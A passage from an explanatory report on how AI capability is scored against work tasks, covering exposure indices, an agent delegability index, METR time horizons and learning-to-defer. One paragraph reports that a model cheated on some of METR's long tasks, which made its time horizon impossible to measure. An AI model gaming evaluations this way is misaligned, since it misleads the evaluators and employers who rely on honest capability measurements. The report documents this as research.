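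Employment could have grown strongly overall while falling in the occupations thought to be most at risk. Broady and colleagues examined 70 occupations and found that, between 2019 and 2024, those with a high probability of automation lost an average of 3% of their jobs and those with a moderate probability lost 6%, while low-risk occupations did better. Employment of telemarketers fell by 51%, consistent with the model. But employment rose by 28% for industrial truck operators, who had a probability of 93%, and by 131% for fashion and other models, who had a probability of 98%. The averages seem to count every occupation equally regardless of size, so one occupation can change them substantially. Excluding fashion and other models would change the high-risk average from a loss of 3% to a loss of about 6%. The period also included the pandemic.

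Scoring whole jobs was part of the problem, because a yes or no about an occupation hides which of its tasks a machine can do. The labels were also uncertain. American Action Forum, a US think tank, points out that the model gave a 94% chance of automation to restaurant servers, whom the researchers had labelled not automatable, and only 41% to judicial law clerks, whom they had labelled automatable. A model can be right when a label is mistaken, but nobody in 2013 could check which was wrong.

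Frey and Osborne noticed that employers can make a task easier for machines by changing its surroundings. One robotics company solved warehouse navigation by putting bar-code stickers on the floor. A score for "navigate a warehouse" would have reflected how hard the task was without the stickers.

### From suitability to time saved

Later researchers moved from scoring jobs to scoring smaller units of work. In 2017 Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell listed conditions that made a task suitable for machine learning. These included well-defined inputs and outputs, plenty of digital examples, clear feedback, some tolerance for error, and no need for special dexterity or long chains of reasoning. With Daniel Rock, they turned the list into a questionnaire for scoring the work activities in O*NET. The condition about reasoning is now the most outdated, since AI systems write long mathematical proofs.

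*The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) describes an index by Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) that links ten applications of AI to the 52 abilities in O*NET and scores an occupation by the abilities it needs. The index therefore has the same weaknesses that lists of human abilities have when used to describe machines, and it contains no tasks.

The most influential rule for language models is based on how much time they save. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) counts a task as exposed if access to a language model would at least halve the time a person needs to do it to the same standard. In the version that researchers often use, a task scores 1 if the model alone would save that much time, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. If an analyst could only cut a four-hour report to two and a quarter hours, the task would score 0 despite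 the substantial saving.

The table applies the five schemes to the refill task. Only the last result is a published rating, and the others follow from each scheme's rules.

| Scheme | Unit | Question | Rater | Output | Refill task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autor and colleagues | Task | Can a machine do it by following explicit rules? | The researchers, using job descriptions | One of four categories | Sending the information is routine; authorising is routine only if rules can settle it |
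| Frey and Osborne | Occupation | Could equipment do all the job's tasks, given enough data? | Experts for 70 jobs, then a statistical model | Probability | No score of its own |
| Brynjolfsson and Mitchell | Work activity | Does it suit machine learning? | People answering a questionnaire | Suitability score | Mixed: digital records, but little tolerance for error |
| Felten and colleagues | Ability | How closely do AI applications relate to it? | People judging the links | Exposure score for an occupation | No score of its own |
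| Eloundou and colleagues | Task | Would a language model at least halve the time? | Human annotators and GPT-4 | 0, 0.5 or 1 | 1, the highest score |

A clinic could therefore correctly describe the same task as fully exposed or as only partly suitable for a machine. Neither description means that a machine should authorise the refill. A task can score 1 from Eloundou and colleagues even if a doctor still makes every decision, only faster.

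### The Agent Delegability Index

In October 2026 Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño published the Agent Delegability Index, which is about whether an agent can do the work itself. A task can have high exposure but low delegability, or the reverse. A language model may greatly speed up writing a radiology report, but a licensed radiologist still has to sign it. A chatbot saves little time in checking a bank statement against a company's accounts, but an agent with access to both can do the whole job.

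Raters place each task at one of four levels, based on the AI agents publicly available in October 2026. These agents can browse the web, write code and operate a computer, but have no body.

- Level 0, no meaningful role: the agent cannot do or noticeably speed up any substantial part of the task.
- Level 1, augmentation: a person does the task, with help from the AI at each step.
- Level 2, partial delegation: the agent carries out substantial parts from a stated goal, but a person has to do at least one essential step, or review and correct the work.
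- Level 3, full delegation: the agent completes the task as well as a competent worker would, and the person only assigns it and accepts the result.

They also record four barriers. A task has a physical barrier if someone must be present or handle things. It has an accountability barrier if law, a licence or professional liability requires a person to do it or sign for it. It has a trust barrier if it depends on care or persuasion in person, and an access barrier if it needs systems, data or places that an agent would not normally reach.

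Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rated all 18,796 task statements in O*NET, one at a time. When they disagreed, as they did on 32.5% of tasks, the lower level counted. This put 25.9% of tasks at level 0, 24.1% at level 1, 47.6% at level 2 and 2.4% at level 3. So agents could do substantial parts of about half the tasks, but could finish very few without a person. Full delegation was most likely for tasks that take a person about twelve minutes, although the models also estimated those times.

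The barriers are probably more useful to an employer than the levels. Physical barriers dominate manual and service jobs, while access is the most common barrier in office work, affecting 64% to 74% of weighted tasks. An employer can often remove an access barrier by giving the agent an account. Accountability barriers, which affect 45% of professionals' weighted tasks, are much harder to remove. Clerical work has the smallest share of tasks with accountability barriers, at 11%, and the largest share that can be fully delegated.

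To score an occupation, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño add up the weights of its tasks at level 2 or 3:

$$\text{Score} = \sum_t w_t \,\mathbf{1}[\text{level}_t \ge 2]$$

Here $w_t$ is the weight of task $t$, the weights in each occupation add up to 1, and the bracketed term is 1 if the task reaches level 2 and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a clerk has three tasks with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first two are at level 2 and the third is at level 1, and an agent could take over 60%, 40% and 10% of the time spent on the three tasks, respectively. The clerk's job scores 80%, though an agent could do only 44% of the work and could not finish any of the tasks.

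Thirteen groups of occupations score 100%, including payroll clerks and database designers. But 6.4% of the database designers' weighted tasks are at level 3, and the models estimated that agents could take over about 65% of the work. Managers score 82%, more than clerical workers at 78%, but hardly any of the managers' tasks reach level 3.

The employment-weighted score across 146 countries is 35.2%, or 2.5% for full delegation alone. It rises from 22.5% in low-income countries to 48.7% in high-income ones, because poorer countries have more farm and manual work. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño call these figures shares of task time, but their weights combine a task's importance with how often workers do it and leave out how long it takes. A one-minute task done every hour would count for more than an equally important task that takes all day once a week. The figures also rely on American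 task descriptions for every country.

### How far to trust the ratings

The two models agreed fairly well, with a weighted kappa of 0.77. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Each model was also fairly consistent when it rated the same tasks twice. Consistent ratings can still be wrong, however. In 2003, for example, most experts would probably have agreed that driving in a city needed a person.

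The two models were consistent in different ways. The world score would be 35.3% using only Sonnet's ratings and 51.4% using only Haiku's. The wording of the instructions also made a large difference. In the same sample of 1,500 tasks, describing Sonnet as a coding agent with tools raised the share it put at level 2 or above from 37.6% to 56.8%.

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño had planned for three people to rate all 1,500 of those tasks independently. To save time and money, they instead had a group, led by one of them and helped by students, rate 300 tasks once each. The group could not see the models' answers, but its ratings agreed well with them (kappa 0.85) and gave exactly the same level for 71% of tasks. Nobody recorded which person rated which task, so disagreement among the human raters can't be measured. A third Anthropic model, which could search the web, also agreed closely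 with the first two, but models from the same company may make the same mistakes.

The human ratings cast the most doubt on the figure for full delegation. The group put 50 of the 300 tasks at level 3, but the models put 42 of those 50 at level 2. The disagreement was mainly about whether someone has to check the agent's work. That depends on how often the agent makes mistakes and how serious they are, and raters can't tell either from a one-sentence task description.

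The treatment of legal barriers adds to the uncertainty. Under the instructions, raters judge technical feasibility and record legal requirements separately. But Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño say a radiology report stays at level 1 or 2 because a radiologist has to sign it. A rater who followed the instructions literally could put the report at level 3 and mark an accountability barrier. The refill task could likewise be at level 2 or 3, depending on how the rater treats the doctor's authority.

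These checks show that several raters have similar beliefs about what agents can do. None of the checks involved an agent attempting the tasks, so they are weaker evidence than a test.

Before collecting the ratings, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño wrote that a correlation above 0.80 with earlier exposure scores would mean their index added little to them. Across occupations, the correlation was 0.93 with the scores of Eloundou and colleagues and 0.89 with those of Felten and colleagues. They concluded that their contribution lies in the levels and barriers, not in a new ranking of occupations. Someone who only wants to know which occupations AI affects most could therefore use their index or an earlier one. Part of the correlation probably comes from the large difference between desk jobs and manual ones. The indexes could still disagree about particular tasks. For example, one might score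 a radiology report higher and a bank reconciliation lower than another does, and these differences could cancel out in an average.

### What people already hand over

Usage data record what people do with AI, so there is no need to guess what it could do. In March 2026 researchers at Anthropic published a measure called observed exposure. A task counts towards the measure if Eloundou and colleagues rated the task as feasible and people use Claude for it often enough at work. Fully automated use gets full weight, and use in which a person works alongside Claude gets half.

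Feasible tasks greatly outnumbered the ones people were using Claude for. In computing and mathematical occupations, exposure was 94% by the scores of Eloundou and colleagues, but observed exposure was only 33%. For example, the researchers agreed that a language model could speed up the refill task but had never seen Claude do it. They suggest that legal limits, missing software and the need for human checks can slow adoption. People may also use other AI products for a task, such as a tool built into a clinic's records system, so its absence from Claude's data doesn't show that they do it unaided.

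The same data offer some support for the older ratings, because 97% of the tasks that people brought to Claude were ones that Eloundou and colleagues had considered feasible. The support is limited, since few people would ask a chatbot to do something it clearly can't, such as pruning a tree.

The Agent Delegability Index correlates at only 0.69 with Claude use across occupations. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño take this as a sign that occupations rank differently by capability than by use. Timing may explain part of the difference, because they compared ratings for the agents of October 2026 with usage data from a 2025 paper.

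For its latest Economic Index report, from June, Anthropic (2026) also asked users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. The answers, from about 9,700 people, were generally higher than observed exposure and lower than the feasibility scores. People with at least 15 years' experience gave a share about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year. Experienced workers may do harder tasks, or know more about what can go wrong in the same tasks. The respondents were not typical workers, since about 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US employees, and only 12% were women.

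The report also shows that how people divide a task with AI depends on the product they use. In Anthropic's chat and office products, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, which Anthropic built for programming, the median session had a single instruction from the user. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code for most kinds of output, and a smaller difference remained when both used Sonnet models. A single delegability score for "write an article" cannot capture how differently people chose to divide similar work in the two settings.

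Usage can also mislead an employer who treats it as advice on what to delegate. People may delegate a task because the agent does it well, because nobody checks the result, or because they dislike doing it. In an earlier report, from January, Anthropic (2026) began estimating how often Claude succeeds, which helps to separate the first reason from the other two.

### From a score to an assignment

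Task scores are most useful for deciding what to examine first. Suppose a clinic lists 200 tasks and has time to study 20. It could start with those at level 2 or 3 that have only an access barrier, since changing permissions might be enough to hand them over. For tasks with an accountability barrier, such as authorising refills, it would do better to ask a lawyer before spending money on software. Scores for whole occupations would help little, because the clinic needs to choose among the tasks within each job.

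The clinic would then have to look at how it does each task itself. The rating for refills describes a typical American clinic, and the models and the human group disagreed on the level for nearly three in ten tasks. A clinic with complete digital records and a written policy on repeat prescriptions could delegate more work than a clinic that relies on the doctor to remember which patients tend to run out early. The clinic could also split the task. An agent might send prescription information to pharmacies by itself and prepare refill requests for a doctor to approve.

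Even a correct level 3 rating doesn't settle whether to assign a task to an agent. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño note that the agent may cost too much relative to local wages, that the systems it needs may not be connected, or that nobody may be willing to take responsibility for its output.

The scores are also poor forecasts of employment. Broady and colleagues compared employment in occupations with high and low scores on a measure of AI applicability based on conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. Between 2019 and 2024, employment grew by 4% in the occupations with the highest scores and fell by about 1% in those with the lowest. Most of that period came before AI agents, so the pattern may not last. But it does show that employers can still want more people in jobs that are highly exposed to AI.

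Anyone who scores an existing list of tasks also assumes that the list will stay the same. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, where people said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. In an older example from Autor and colleagues, cash machines took over much of the work of bank tellers, although they could not verify a signature or make polite conversation while counting out the money. An analyst who had scored the teller's tasks one by one would have marked the signature check as a serious barrier, but banks removed the need for it by giving customers a PIN.

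## How well task categories predict AI performance

A typology helps someone assign work only if tasks of the same type are about equally hard for the machine. Otherwise, a model's results on some tasks of a type are little help in predicting how it will do on others. Researchers can test this by running AI models on many tasks and comparing the results within and between types. In these tests, the broad categories that most people use have not predicted performance well.

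### Two tasks for management consultants

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) reported an early test, run a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4. They randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write instructions for it. One task was to develop and market a new product, which involved ideas, analysis and persuasive writing. The other was a brand strategy case with a spreadsheet and interview notes, and the notes contained an important clue.

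Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that on the product task, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster, and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. The less skilled half gained more. On the brand task, 84.5% of the consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received the overview. GPT-4 had processed the numbers correctly but missed the clue, and many consultants accepted its wrong conclusion.

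Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary of what AI could do a "jagged frontier", because tasks that seem equally hard to people can fall on opposite sides of it. Most typologies would put the two assignments in their study in the same category. Autor and colleagues, for example, would probably call both non-routine analysis. A manager couldn't use the frontier to sort tasks instead, because she finds out which side a task is on only by trying it.

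The researchers designed the brand task to be hard for GPT-4, so the experiment shows that such tasks existed but not how common they were. It also does not show which tasks a December 2026 model would get wrong.

### Forty-one models on thousands of work tasks

A much larger study gives a better idea of how far results vary between types of work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT used GPT-4 to pick out tasks in the O*NET database where a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. They wrote up to two concrete examples of each, for a total of 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. Five models, from a pool of 41, attempted each example. People with experience of the work then rated each answer from 1 to 9, according to how they thought a manager would see it.

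Across all models and tasks, 60% of answers were rated at least good enough to use without edits (a score of 7 or higher), 49.7% at least as good as an average worker's (8 or higher), and 27% better than an average worker's (9).

The table shows five of the study's 22 job families. The last column gives the change in the success rate, from a starting rate of 60%, when a task takes a person ten times as long.

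| Job family | Answers usable without edits | Change for tasks ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | None detectable |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | Down about 7 points |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | Down about 3.5 points |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% | None detectable |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | None detectable |

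Repair work ranks highest because the study covered only the parts of each job that involve text, such as writing up a fault, and left out purely physical work.

The share of usable answers differs by less than 20 percentage points between job families, so knowing the family barely helps predict whether a single answer will be usable. Someone who guessed that every answer would be usable would be right 60% of the time. Knowing the job family would change that guess only for legal work, where it would raise accuracy from 49.8% to 50.2%. Job families are very coarse, and a finer typology might predict better. But managers often talk about AI at this level, as when they say it is good at office work and bad at law.

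### Gradual or abrupt improvement

Mertens and colleagues were mainly interested in how AI improves. In what they call a "crashing wave", models go from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding within a short time, so workers have little warning. In a "rising tide", models get somewhat better at almost everything at once. To tell which was happening, the researchers looked at how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. They fitted the curve

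$$\Pr(\text{usable}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta\log_{10}T)}}$$

where $T$ is the time the task takes a person, $\alpha$ sets the height of the curve and $\beta$ its slope. If the slope is steep, a modest improvement carries models over a threshold for tasks of a certain length and changes little elsewhere. If it is shallow, the same improvement raises success on short and long tasks alike.

Success rates fell only gradually as tasks got longer, with a slope of −0.27. A model that succeeded on 60% of tasks of one length would succeed on about 53% of tasks ten times as long. Newer models had almost the same slope as older ones but did better at every length. The best models of mid-2024 succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and by the third quarter of 2025 the best models succeeded on more than 70%. If progress continued at that rate, models would succeed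 on 88% to 97% of the study's tasks by 2030, at the lowest acceptable quality. The researchers consider this a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow.

The same progress looks much faster when measured by task length. The length of task that models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, while the failure rate took between 2.2 and 2.8 years to halve. This is because success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, so a small rise in success greatly increases the task length at which models succeed 60% of the time. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure the change in success rates, and an employer should too, because it is closer to what she would notice at work.

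High reliability was rare. During the period studied, no model reached a predicted success rate of 80% on tasks longer than about five minutes.

### METR's measurements of task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has made task length the best-known summary of what AI can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people first do most of the tasks to establish how long they take. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and the researchers fit a curve of its success against human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results.

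AI success falls much faster with task length in METR's results than in MIT's. Mertens and colleagues give a slope of −1.08 for METR's original results, which would lower success from 60% to about 34% for a task ten times as long. They found that leaving out METR's shortest tasks barely changed the slope, and that errors in their own task times would have to be implausibly large to explain the difference. They think it more likely that the tasks themselves differ, since finding a subtle bug has a more definite answer than most office work.

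The design of the MIT tasks may also flatten the curve. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, and the models were told to keep their answers under 700 words. But ten-hour tasks often take that long because people have to find documents, work through files and wait for colleagues to reply. Without that work, a long task is more like a short one. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that they excluded such work, though they add that the word limit might have made long tasks harder for the models. Their case for gradual improvement is therefore strongest for self-contained written work.

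Even on METR's own tasks, length predicts an AI's average success rate much better than its result on a particular task. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So for most of these tasks, the outcome depended on some stable feature other than length. A manager with one of these tasks would learn more from running the agent on it a few times than from knowing how long it takes a person.

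Task difficulty also rises unevenly with length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model could therefore get from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one far more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours. The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible error in them moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

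By 2026 the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models, even after METR (2026) had enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five tasks took 16 hours or longer, and that METR could not give a reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some of them. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

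### Work that is hard to check

In November, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which was meant to address both the shortage of long tasks and the narrow range of work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

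The models did worse on a few tasks that called for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked the models to design new AI tests for its staff to use, and the staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One explanation is that developers train models by trial and error on problems a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, and that this training is harder when nobody can define success or when confirming it takes a long time.

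Whether someone can easily check the result seems to predict AI performance better than job family does, but it is still an imperfect predictor. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power more efficiently than human experts when choosing AI experiments, but was only "borderline above the bar" when designing METR's tests. Both tasks involve research judgement, so a typology that put them in a single category would be wrong about one of them. Models had also improved quickly, since every one was "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

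Companies' own data show a similar spread within a single job label, such as "AI research engineering". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers use coding agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training new models but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). They completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours.

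A success rate of 46% on tasks of a few hours is hard to reconcile with a horizon of a week. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that at an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The size of the gap is uncertain because he estimated METR horizons for these models from a different index of ability. Employees may also assign tasks that nobody could finish, whereas people had completed most of METR's tasks. But METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that agents do worse on messy ones. A company using the chart to assign work should expect much shorter horizons on its own tasks.

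### How fast a capability table ages

"Remote Labor Index" (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a benchmark that gives AI agents real paid freelance projects, in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis, and measures how often their work is judged at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at the time. If an agency that hires freelancers had used that result to draw up a table of which projects to give to AI, it would reasonably have assigned almost every row to humans.

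Thirteen months later, Anthropic (November 2026) reported in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. If the agency had kept its table, the table would by then have been wrong about roughly two projects in five. It would also have needed a separate column for each model, because the only slightly older Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%.

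A sudden jump in AI performance on whole projects could come from gradual improvement on their smaller steps. Suppose a project has 20 steps, each has the same chance of success, and one failure spoils the result. If the chance of success for each step rises from 83% to 96%, the chance for the whole project rises from about 2.5% to about 44%. Someone who uses AI for single steps would see steady progress, while someone who hands over whole projects would see it fail almost every time and then, a year later, succeed almost half the time. Whether progress looks gradual or abrupt therefore depends partly on how large the typology's tasks are.

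Forecasting doesn't remove the need to retest. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest software time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her software forecasts already seemed much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval for that figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which was too wide to show how wrong she was.

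### Similar ability, different guessing

Two models that answer about the same share of factual questions correctly can still need different treatment, because one declines to answer the rest and the other guesses. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this difference with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. The test's "hallucination rate" looks only at the questions a model did not answer correctly, and is the share of those that it answered wrongly instead of declining.

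Artificial Analysis put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (November 2026). A month earlier, it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...". The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort and Carbon at high effort, so the comparison isn't exact, but effort settings seem unlikely to explain so large a difference.

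Suppose an office gives 1,000 factual queries to each of two models, and each model knows the answers to 800 (an invented figure). If the first model guesses on 59% of the remaining 200, the office gets 118 wrong answers and 82 admissions that the model doesn't know. If the second guesses on 11%, the office gets 22 wrong answers and 178 admissions. The office can pass the admissions straight to a person, but it can find the wrong answers only by checking every answer. A table listing both models at 80% on factual queries would omit this difference, which matters most for deciding how much human checking to pay for.

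### Matching demands to abilities

If broad task types predict performance badly because the tasks within them make different demands, one remedy is to measure each task's demands and each model's abilities on the same scales. Human ability lists can't be used reliably for this, since they come from differences between people. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) built scales for this purpose in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and named the resulting set of rated questions ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels.

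ADeLe has 18 scales. Most describe cognitive demands, such as attention, logical reasoning, modelling other people's minds, and recognising what one doesn't know. Five cover fields of knowledge, including everyday knowledge and the natural sciences. The rest cover other features that make a question harder, such as how unusual it is. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, and each level has a written description and examples. The researchers had GPT-4o rate about 16,000 questions from 20 existing benchmarks on these scales, and tested 15 language models on the same questions.

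They then looked at how each model's success changed as the demand on one scale rose. The model's ability on that scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. In a simple version, the chance of success is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-d)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $d$ is the demand and $a$ sets how sharply success falls. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has an ability of 3.5 in quantitative reasoning and that $a$ is 1.5. It would then succeed on about 90% of questions at level 2 and about 32% at level 4, if nothing else about them was difficult. A real question makes several demands at once, so the researchers trained a separate predictor that uses all the demand levels together.

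The predictor was right about 88% of the time for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. This is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting success would be right 80% of the time for a model that answers 80% of questions correctly. Demand levels also generally predicted better than methods based on the wording of the questions, especially for kinds of task the predictor had not seen before. This result is more useful because managers face the same problem whenever new work arrives.

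The scales also help explain why a category can mislead. A civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning also required specialist knowledge, so a model could reason well and still fail. Someone who treated that failure as evidence of poor reasoning would have drawn the wrong conclusion about other reasoning tasks.

The approach has only had a fair test on text questions with known answers. When an agent spends a day on a job, its hardest demand may appear halfway through, such as when a supplier's website is missing a price, and nobody could have rated that demand in advance. The models in the study are also old, and each new model has to answer a large set of questions before anyone can draw up its profile.

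The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has published a simpler set of scales for governments. *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025) rates AI on nine abilities from 1 to 5, where 5 means AI matches everything people can do. More than 50 experts contributed, and they rated AI as of late 2024 at level 3 in language, creativity, vision, and the combined category of knowledge, learning and memory. They rated it at level 2 in social interaction, problem solving, critical thinking (including awareness of its own limits), physical manipulation and robotic intelligence.

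These ratings are easy to understand, and they cover robots and social skills, which ADeLe mostly leaves out. But they describe AI as a whole, so they can't help anyone choose between two models, and a single level covers a very wide range of tasks. The OECD did not test whether they predict how well a system will do a given job. The ratings are also out of date. About two years before AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, the OECD rated it at level 2 for problem solving, the level for systems that work on fairly well-defined problems. An employer might use the nine headings as a checklist, but she would need her own evidence for the levels.

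### Assigning work case by case

Someone with enough data can assign each case separately instead of relying on task types. In machine learning this is called learning to defer, and it uses a program that either answers a case or passes it to a person. Computer scientists had long studied programs that decline to answer when their confidence is low, but low confidence is a poor reason to hand over a case that the person would also get wrong. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) therefore had the program account for how accurate the person was likely to be.

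The loss function adds up the harm from both kinds of decision:

$$L = \sum_i \big[(1-r_i)\,\ell(h_i, y_i) + r_i\,(\ell(m_i, y_i)+c)\big]$$

For case $i$, $r_i$ is 1 if the program defers to the person and 0 if it answers. The program's answer is $h_i$, the person's answer is $m_i$ and the correct answer is $y_i$. The loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and $c$ is the penalty for using the person's time, measured in errors. The best rule is to defer whenever the person's chance of being wrong, plus $c$, is smaller than the program's chance of being wrong.

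In an invented example, a clinic receives 100 photographs of moles and wants to know which need a biopsy. A dermatologist's time costs a tenth as much as an error, so $c$ is 0.1.

| Photograph | Number | Model right | Dermatologist right | Loss per case, model | Loss per case, dermatologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70 | 97% | 95% | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Blurred | 20 | 75% | 80% | 0.25 | 0.30 |
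| Mole partly under a tattoo | 10 | 55% | 90% | 0.45 | 0.20 |

The dermatologist is more accurate overall, with 8.5 expected errors to the model's 11.6. A rule that gave "judging moles" to the better performer would send her every photograph, for a total loss of 18.5 including her time. The deferral rule sends her only the ten photographs with tattoos. She is also slightly better than the model at blurred ones, but not by enough to justify her time. Under this rule, the clinic expects 8.1 errors and a total loss of 9.1, both lower than if the dermatologist or the model worked alone.

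In practice, the program has to learn the chances in the table from past cases that include both the correct answer and the person's answer. The loss above is hard to use for training because it jumps between whole numbers of errors. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) introduces a smoother substitute that treats "defer" as one more possible answer, alongside the diagnoses. Training raises the program's score for the correct diagnosis in every case, and also raises its score for deferring when the person was right. Mozannar and Sontag proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the best rule for the simple case where using the person's time carries no penalty.

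The method has done well on medical records. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) tested a related system on past UK breast screening cases in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. The system produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual practice of two readers with an arbitrator, missed no more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. The simulation used decisions clinicians had already made, so it couldn't show how they would behave if they saw only the cases a machine had passed on to them.

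A deferral rule can fail without warning when the cases change. Suppose patients start using a new phone whose camera smooths out skin texture, and the model's accuracy on ordinary photographs drops from 97% to 80%. The program still leaves those photographs to the model, because it learned that the model handles them well, and the total loss rises from 9.1 to 21. The loss would be 17.5 if the program sent ordinary photographs to the dermatologist instead.

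It can also fail when the people change. If a trainee who gets only half of the tattooed moles right replaces the dermatologist, the clinic would do better to leave those to the model, which gets 55% right. The same dermatologist's performance may also change, because she now sees only difficult photographs and gets little practice with ordinary ones. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) addresses part of the problem with a program that adjusts to an unfamiliar expert using a small sample of that person's decisions. Someone still has to collect the sample and notice when a new one is needed.

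Deferral makes such changes harder to notice, because the clinic stops learning how the dermatologist would have judged the photographs the model handles alone. The clinic can recover some of this information by sending her a random sample. If the model handles 1,000 ordinary photographs a month and she reviews 50, the sample would contain one or two of the model's mistakes before the new phone and about ten afterwards.

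## Reasons to keep a task human that do not depend on ability

Some reasons to keep a task human remain even when a machine is more accurate. A patient may want to hear about her cancer from a doctor, a father may want to read the bedtime story himself, or a law may allow only an official to refuse a benefit. A deferral rule, which weighs accuracy against the cost of a person's time, can't account for these reasons. The Agent Delegability Index records some of them as barriers to handing work over, while other typologies sort tasks mainly by risk, responsibility and meaning.

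### Motivation, difficulty, risk and trust

Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, proposed four factors that affect whether people want to delegate a task to AI:

- Motivation is how much the person enjoys the task, wants to master it or considers it valuable.
- Difficulty covers the effort, expertise, creativity and social skill it takes, and how confident the person is that a human can do it.
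- Risk covers whether someone must answer for mistakes, how easily an unpredictable situation could cause failure, and how much harm failure would do.
- Trust covers the machine's ability, whether it will protect the person's interests, and whether she needs it to explain itself.

An online survey in the United States tested the framework on 100 tasks, from jury service to cleaning the house. It collected 1,000 responses, each about one task. Half the respondents imagined doing the task themselves, and half imagined asking someone else, such as a doctor, to do it. All respondents then chose between a person working alone (scored 1), a person leading with AI help (2), AI leading with a person's help (3) and AI working alone (4).

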